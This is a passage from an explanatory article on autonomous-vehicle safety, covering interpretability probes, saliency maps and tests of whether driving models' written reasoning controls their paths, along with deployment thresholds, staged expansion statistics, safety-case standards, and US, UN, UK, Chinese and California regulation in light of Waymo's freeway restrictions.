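This is good evidence that the predictions influence the plan, at least in these models, but weaker evidence that better predictions make driving safer. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake. The "plan" is also the second probe's estimate, so the experiment doesn't show how the car would have driven. The two policies were much simpler than a commercial system and were trained on scenes without traffic lights.

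Waymo's engineers could use the same approach on the events of 18 May, if the relevant part of their system is a neural network. They would train a probe to distinguish open lanes from closed ones, then replay the recordings. If the probe detected the closure while the car drove between the cones, the network had represented the closure but probably gave it too little weight. In that case, strengthening the internal signal for a closed lane should make the car stay out. If the probe found nothing, the network more likely failed to recognize the closure, though a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

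### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $y$ is an output such as braking and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. An engineer can draw such a map for any frame, which makes it a convenient first step in an investigation.

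The method works badly when a car fails to do something. For example, the one-neuron network in the section on proof calculates braking from the gap ahead and the closing speed. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of zero, its sum is −1, so the car doesn't brake. A slightly different gap or speed wouldn't change that, so both attributions are zero. The map is blank, even though the car isn't braking because the gap is long. Other methods compare the image with a reference, such as a black image, but the result depends on the choice of reference.

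A saliency map can also look convincing without explaining much. If it highlights the cones, they affected the output, but the network might have treated them as a barrier or as the edges of a lane. Some maps mostly trace the outlines of objects. Engineers can check for this by scrambling the network's weights and redrawing the map. If it barely changes, it reflects the image more than the policy. Erasing the cones from the image and checking whether the planned path changes is more informative, as Yang and colleagues did with pedestrians.

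### Written reasoning

Driving models built on vision-language models can generate explanations in words. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, for example, produces a planned path and a short text about what the car should do and why, which might read "slow down because cones close the right lane". An investigator can read this text without special tools, but it may not be the reason for the path. The network also receives the camera images, so it could plan the path from those and generate a matching text that has no effect on the path.

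Researchers can test this by changing the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's text mentions cones and the car slows down in 95 of 100 scenes with a closed lane. They then replace the text with "the road is clear" and keep the images the same. If the car still slows down in 93 scenes, the text had almost no effect. If it slows down in 20, the text largely controlled the path. The original text and path agreed in 95 scenes either way, so agreement alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Developers can also train a model to make its text and path agree, which makes agreement even weaker evidence.

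A text that contradicts the images is an unusual input, so the model might respond to the contradiction instead of the text's content. Researchers can reduce this problem by using two texts that both fit the scene, such as "stay behind the lorry" and "overtake the lorry".

Even text that controls the car's path may describe the road wrongly. If a model generates "the lane is open" and the car then drives between the cones, the text explains the driving, but engineers still have to find out why the model generated it.

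### Explanations that predict the next failure

The explanation that Waymo's cars sometimes fail to recognise construction zones fits all the incursions so far, but it would fit any future one equally well, so it doesn't help predict which closures the cars will enter next.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet passes 1,000 closures a month and enters ten of them. A general explanation like this one covers those ten, but it also applies to the 990 that the cars didn't enter. A more specific explanation might be that the cars enter when the cones are far apart and another vehicle is merging from behind. If that describes only 50 closures, including eight of the ten entered, the risk is 16% at those 50 and about 0.2% at the rest. The operator could then prevent most of the entries by routing cars around 50 closures, and engineers would know which situations to recreate in simulation.

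Engineers can easily find such a pattern afterwards by coincidence, especially when failures are correlated. Suppose they describe each event with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it was raining, and each feature is irrelevant and equally likely to be present or absent. With 13 independent events, the chance that all of them match on at least one feature is only about 0.5%. But if the events within each of Waymo's three spring dates were the same situation repeated, there are only three independent cases, and they would match on about five of the 20 features by chance.

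Engineers can guard against this by writing down an explanation before they look at new events. Waymo could use its June explanation to rank all the closures its cars passed between 25 June and 9 November by how likely a car was to enter them, without using the outcomes. If the closures that cars did enter ranked near the top, the explanation had predictive value and the repair was at fault. If they were scattered through the list, Waymo's engineers had probably misunderstood the failure or found only part of its cause. They could test their next explanation the same way during the current freeway tests, while a specialist is still at the wheel to take over.

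## How should deployment be limited while failures stay uncertain?

Keeping Waymo's cars off California's freeways protects road workers, but human drivers then make more of those trips. If Waymo's cars would have injured fewer people overall, the ban leads to more injuries in total. Regulators face the same problem on a much larger scale when they decide how safe driverless cars must be before the public can use them.

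### The case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared three policies in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). One allowed the sale of driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never saved lives under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early deployment also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

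These results depend on assumptions that the user supplies. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list them: how much total driving grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, how quickly people adopt driverless cars and how much extra travel this causes, how safe the cars are at launch and later, and whether cars already sold can receive upgrades. The model doesn't predict any of these. The researchers ran it for 500 combinations, two of which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes in detail:

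| | Launch when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of miles are driverless | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simple calculation gives almost the same ratio between the two totals. It assumes that adoption rises linearly to 80% and stays there, safety also improves linearly, and total driving stays constant. By 2070, the early launch would prevent about 21 years' worth of road deaths and the late launch about 11. Only 1.4 of those 21 years' worth would come before 2035. Almost all the benefit of launching early therefore comes from having more driverless cars on the road once they are very safe, rather than from the years when they are only slightly safer than people.

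The argument for early deployment is therefore much weaker if cars can become very safe without it. In the same calculation, cars that went on sale in 2026 already 90% safer, and took 30 years to account for 80% of miles driven, would save about as many lives by 2070 as the 2020 launch. Kalra and Groves considered rapid improvement without widespread deployment but called it implausible.

Waymo's record supports limited deployment more than it supports waiting. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. The record excludes freeways, and Waymo had to put cars on public roads to achieve it.

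RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and states that he had no influence on the research.

### Objections to a 10% threshold

A driving policy can reduce total deaths while raising the risk for some people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 among pedestrians and cyclists. A policy that causes 60 deaths in vehicles and 30 among pedestrians and cyclists over the same distance is 10% safer overall, but it kills 50% more people outside vehicles, who never chose to use it. Some passengers would also be at greater risk. A careful driver whose risk of dying is half the average would raise that risk by 80% by switching to a car that is 10% safer than average.

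Kalra and Groves's model adds up all deaths, so it can't be used to answer this objection. A regulator could partly answer it by setting separate limits for groups such as pedestrians and road workers, although checking those limits would take more miles of driving.

Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. Kalra herself says that a major backlash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash would cut the lives saved by the early launch from 1.1 million to 300,000. The early launch would still save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of a backlash was above 65%. A much smaller chance would justify a wait of only a few years.

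The 2023 Cruise crash led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi service, but Waymo kept expanding. The public may react differently if a driverless car is clearly at fault for a death.

The most practical objection is that nobody could show that a car had reached the threshold. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles, nearly 190 times Waymo's driverless total, and showing a 10% reduction in injuries takes about 720 million miles. RAND's article acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling whether a car is safer than a human driver. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020) adds that there isn't even a standard definition of safety.

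A regulator who asks for strong statistical evidence will approve only cars that are much safer than human drivers, whatever the official threshold. To allow cars that are only slightly safer, the regulator has to accept weaker evidence and the risk that some approved cars will turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers.

### Expanding in stages

Regulators can reduce the harm from a wrong decision by allowing only a small deployment at first, usually with limits on area, speed, weather and fleet size. In a small area, engineers can check most of the junctions before the cars use them. A speed limit makes crashes less severe, since a car at 25 mph has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph. Weather limits keep the cars out of conditions that the training data barely covers.

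A limit on fleet size matters most when all the cars share a fault. Suppose a software update causes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles, each car drives 600 miles a day, and the operator takes a day to notice. A fleet of 20 cars would make 12 errors, while a fleet of 4,000 would make 2,400. An operator with a large fleet can get much of the same protection by sending each update to a few cars first.

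Waymo's service has grown in stages. Freeway rides came five years after its public driverless service began in Phoenix. In November 2025, the California DMV approved a much larger area covering the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Engadget reports that Waymo expanded its service in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026. By November, it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway rides in only five (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

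The rule of three can help to decide how large each stage should be. After $n$ miles without a serious crash, it gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ per mile, so over a next stage of $m$ miles,

$$\text{expected serious crashes} \;\le\; \frac{3m}{n}$$

If the regulator wants this to be no more than one, the next stage can be at most a third as long as all the driving so far. Suppose a fleet has driven 5 million miles without a serious crash:

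| Miles so far with no serious crash | Upper limit per million miles | Longest next stage | Serious crashes by human drivers over that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 million | 0.60 | 1.7 million miles | 0.35 |
| 6.7 million | 0.45 | 2.2 million | 0.47 |
| 8.9 million | 0.34 | 3.0 million | 0.62 |
| 11.9 million | 0.25 | 4.0 million | 0.83 |
| 15.8 million | 0.19 | 5.3 million | 1.11 |

The last column uses Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. At the start, the cars could be almost three times as dangerous as human drivers, but even then the expected number of serious crashes in the next stage would be only about 0.65 higher than with human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would finish that stage in four weeks. By the last row, the upper limit is below the human rate, so the regulator could reasonably allow faster growth.

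If the policy's true crash rate stays the same and expansion stops at the first serious crash, there is at most a 5% chance that the fleet ever reaches a stage where its true rate is above the limit. Expansion can continue after that crash, but it should slow down. With one serious crash in 8.9 million miles, the limit rises to 0.53 per million, and the next stage can be at most 1.9 million miles long, down from 3.0 million.

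The calculation also assumes that the next stage resembles the earlier ones. When a fleet that has driven only on city streets moves to freeways, $n$ goes back to zero, and the formula allows no driverless freeway miles. The operator has to justify the first ones with other evidence, such as supervised driving and simulation.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case organises that other evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "the cars will not enter closed freeway lanes", and divides it into smaller claims that engineers can check. These might be that the cars receive the locations of planned closures, recognise cones and signs at unplanned ones, and stay out of a closed lane even when a fast vehicle is approaching from behind. Engineers need evidence for each smaller claim and must state their assumptions. If a road crew moves the cones without telling anyone, a claim that relies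 on mapped closures fails, so engineers must show that the cameras or lidar would still detect the closure.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should cover. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, and calls for an independent assessment. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim to be false. A suitable indicator would be the number of closed lanes a vehicle enters per 1,000 closures it passes. UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

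ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but doesn't recognise an unusual barrier. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can fix or avoid the known hazardous scenarios. They have to search widely for the unknown ones, for example through road driving and varied simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The share of new kinds of event in the Good–Turing estimate would be useful evidence for this long-tail problem. A developer may turn its own acceptance criterion into a target number of miles, but the standard sets no general threshold.

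ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements for each AI component, training and test data that suit those requirements, an analysis of the component's possible errors, and monitoring after release. A developer using NVIDIA's dataset, in which 5% of the hours were on snow or ice, would have to explain why that was enough for a car meant to drive in winter. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how many hours or miles would be enough.

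The main weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking approval writes it. Experts may also overlook the same hazard as the company. A case can go out of date quickly too. An argument that Waymo's cars would wait for school buses might have been sound until the August 2025 update to their prediction software. Developers therefore need to recheck the case for every release, including the parts an update isn't meant to affect.

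### How the main rules compare

| Rules | Evidence before driverless use | Monitoring afterwards | Who can restrict operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets general safety standards | Crash reports and defect investigations | NHTSA, mainly through recalls |
| UN regulation | Audited safety management, a safety case and several kinds of test | Reports from the manufacturer on cars in service | National authorities |
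| UK | Government authorisation, and a licensed operator if nobody in the car is in charge | Government assessment and incident investigations | The transport secretary |
| China (2023 pilot rules) | Tests and a safety assessment, then a trial in a set area | Operating and accident data | Ministries and local governments |
| California | 50,000 driverless test miles and a described safety case | Crashes, mileage, stopped cars and police notices | The DMV, with separate rules for paid rides from another regulator |

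American federal law relies mostly on action after a problem appears. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal standards don't address automated driving systems, as Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar pointed out in 2020. A car can therefore meet every standard for brakes and airbags even if its policy drives badly. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall when it finds a safety defect, but by then the cars are already on the road. The House passed a bill for a national framework in September 2017, but the Senate never passed it.

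The UN rules require much more before approval. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley), so it doesn't automatically bind the United States.

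Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and must show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026). The companion text also requires virtual, track and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) calls the approach "performance-based", while Sidley notes that the draft had no explicit performance metrics. They can both be right, because the rules describe how well the car should drive without giving a number.

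The January draft required cars to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Kalra and Groves's model, because the average includes people who drive drunk or drowsy, but it is harder to check against crash records, since nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover or how often they crash.

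The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. The government must write safety principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. A car must be authorised as able to drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The transport secretary must monitor the cars against the principles and can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow some passenger services earlier under permits.

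China has limited deployment through pilots. Under a notice that four ministries issued in November 2023, a manufacturer and an operator apply together, and their vehicle may drive in a limited area after tests and a safety assessment. The authorities can suspend a pilot if serious problems appear. The transport ministry's trial guidelines, published in December 2023, let fully driverless taxis use remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one remote staff member for every three cars.

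That staffing ratio would make a large difference in an emergency like San Francisco's power cut. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need at least 334 remote staff. If every car requested help once an hour, each worker would get about three requests an hour.

### California's permits

California's current rules took effect in stages after their approval on 28 April 2026. To deploy ordinary driverless cars, a company must first test with safety drivers and then without them, covering 50,000 miles in each phase, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy lorries must cover 500,000 miles in each phase.

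Meeting these mileage thresholds is weak evidence of safety. If a fleet drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on its injury crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. A fleet with ten times the human rate would have a 15% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The rules also don't require a crash-free record, although a company must report its crashes and hard braking when it applies.

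Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, including how it deals with hardware and software faults, the limits of the intended function, AI, cybersecurity and daily operation. The ISO standards cover some of the same topics, but the deployment rules refer only to "relevant standards and best practices". The DMV may consult outside experts, and it approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't quantify.

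Companies must also describe how a failing car would stop safely, including moving out of traffic "to the extent practicable". Given the Cruise crash, a good safety case would explain when the car should stay where it is.

A company needs new approval before it adds a road type or area, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, changes its operating hours or removes a weather restriction. It has to update the safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles in the intended conditions, with or without a safety driver. The list of changes that need approval doesn't include a larger fleet or new driving software, which are two of the changes that most increase the harm from a shared fault. A company could therefore go from 100 cars to 1,000, or retrain its policy, without applying to the DMV again.

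After deployment, the company reports its crashes, and every quarter it reports its mileage and any cars that got stuck. If the DMV publishes the mileage reports, outsiders should be able to calculate crash rates for companies besides Waymo. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices could reveal failures that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet.

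The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area, road types, weather or hours, or require a test driver in the car. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force while it waits. In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In 2026, it took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways but let them continue on other streets. The DMV can also immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. Since Waymo's November recall apparently covers its whole driverless fleet, the DMV seems to have had the power to stop all of Waymo's driverless cars in California.

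To have the freeway restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News. The DMV's public statements don't specify an acceptable failure rate. Miles driven would be a poor measure because most freeway miles have no closure. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo's test cars would need to encounter about 3,000 varied closures with the same software and enter none of them. A specialist's takeover near a closure would have to count as an entry unless a replay showed convincingly that the car would have stayed out.
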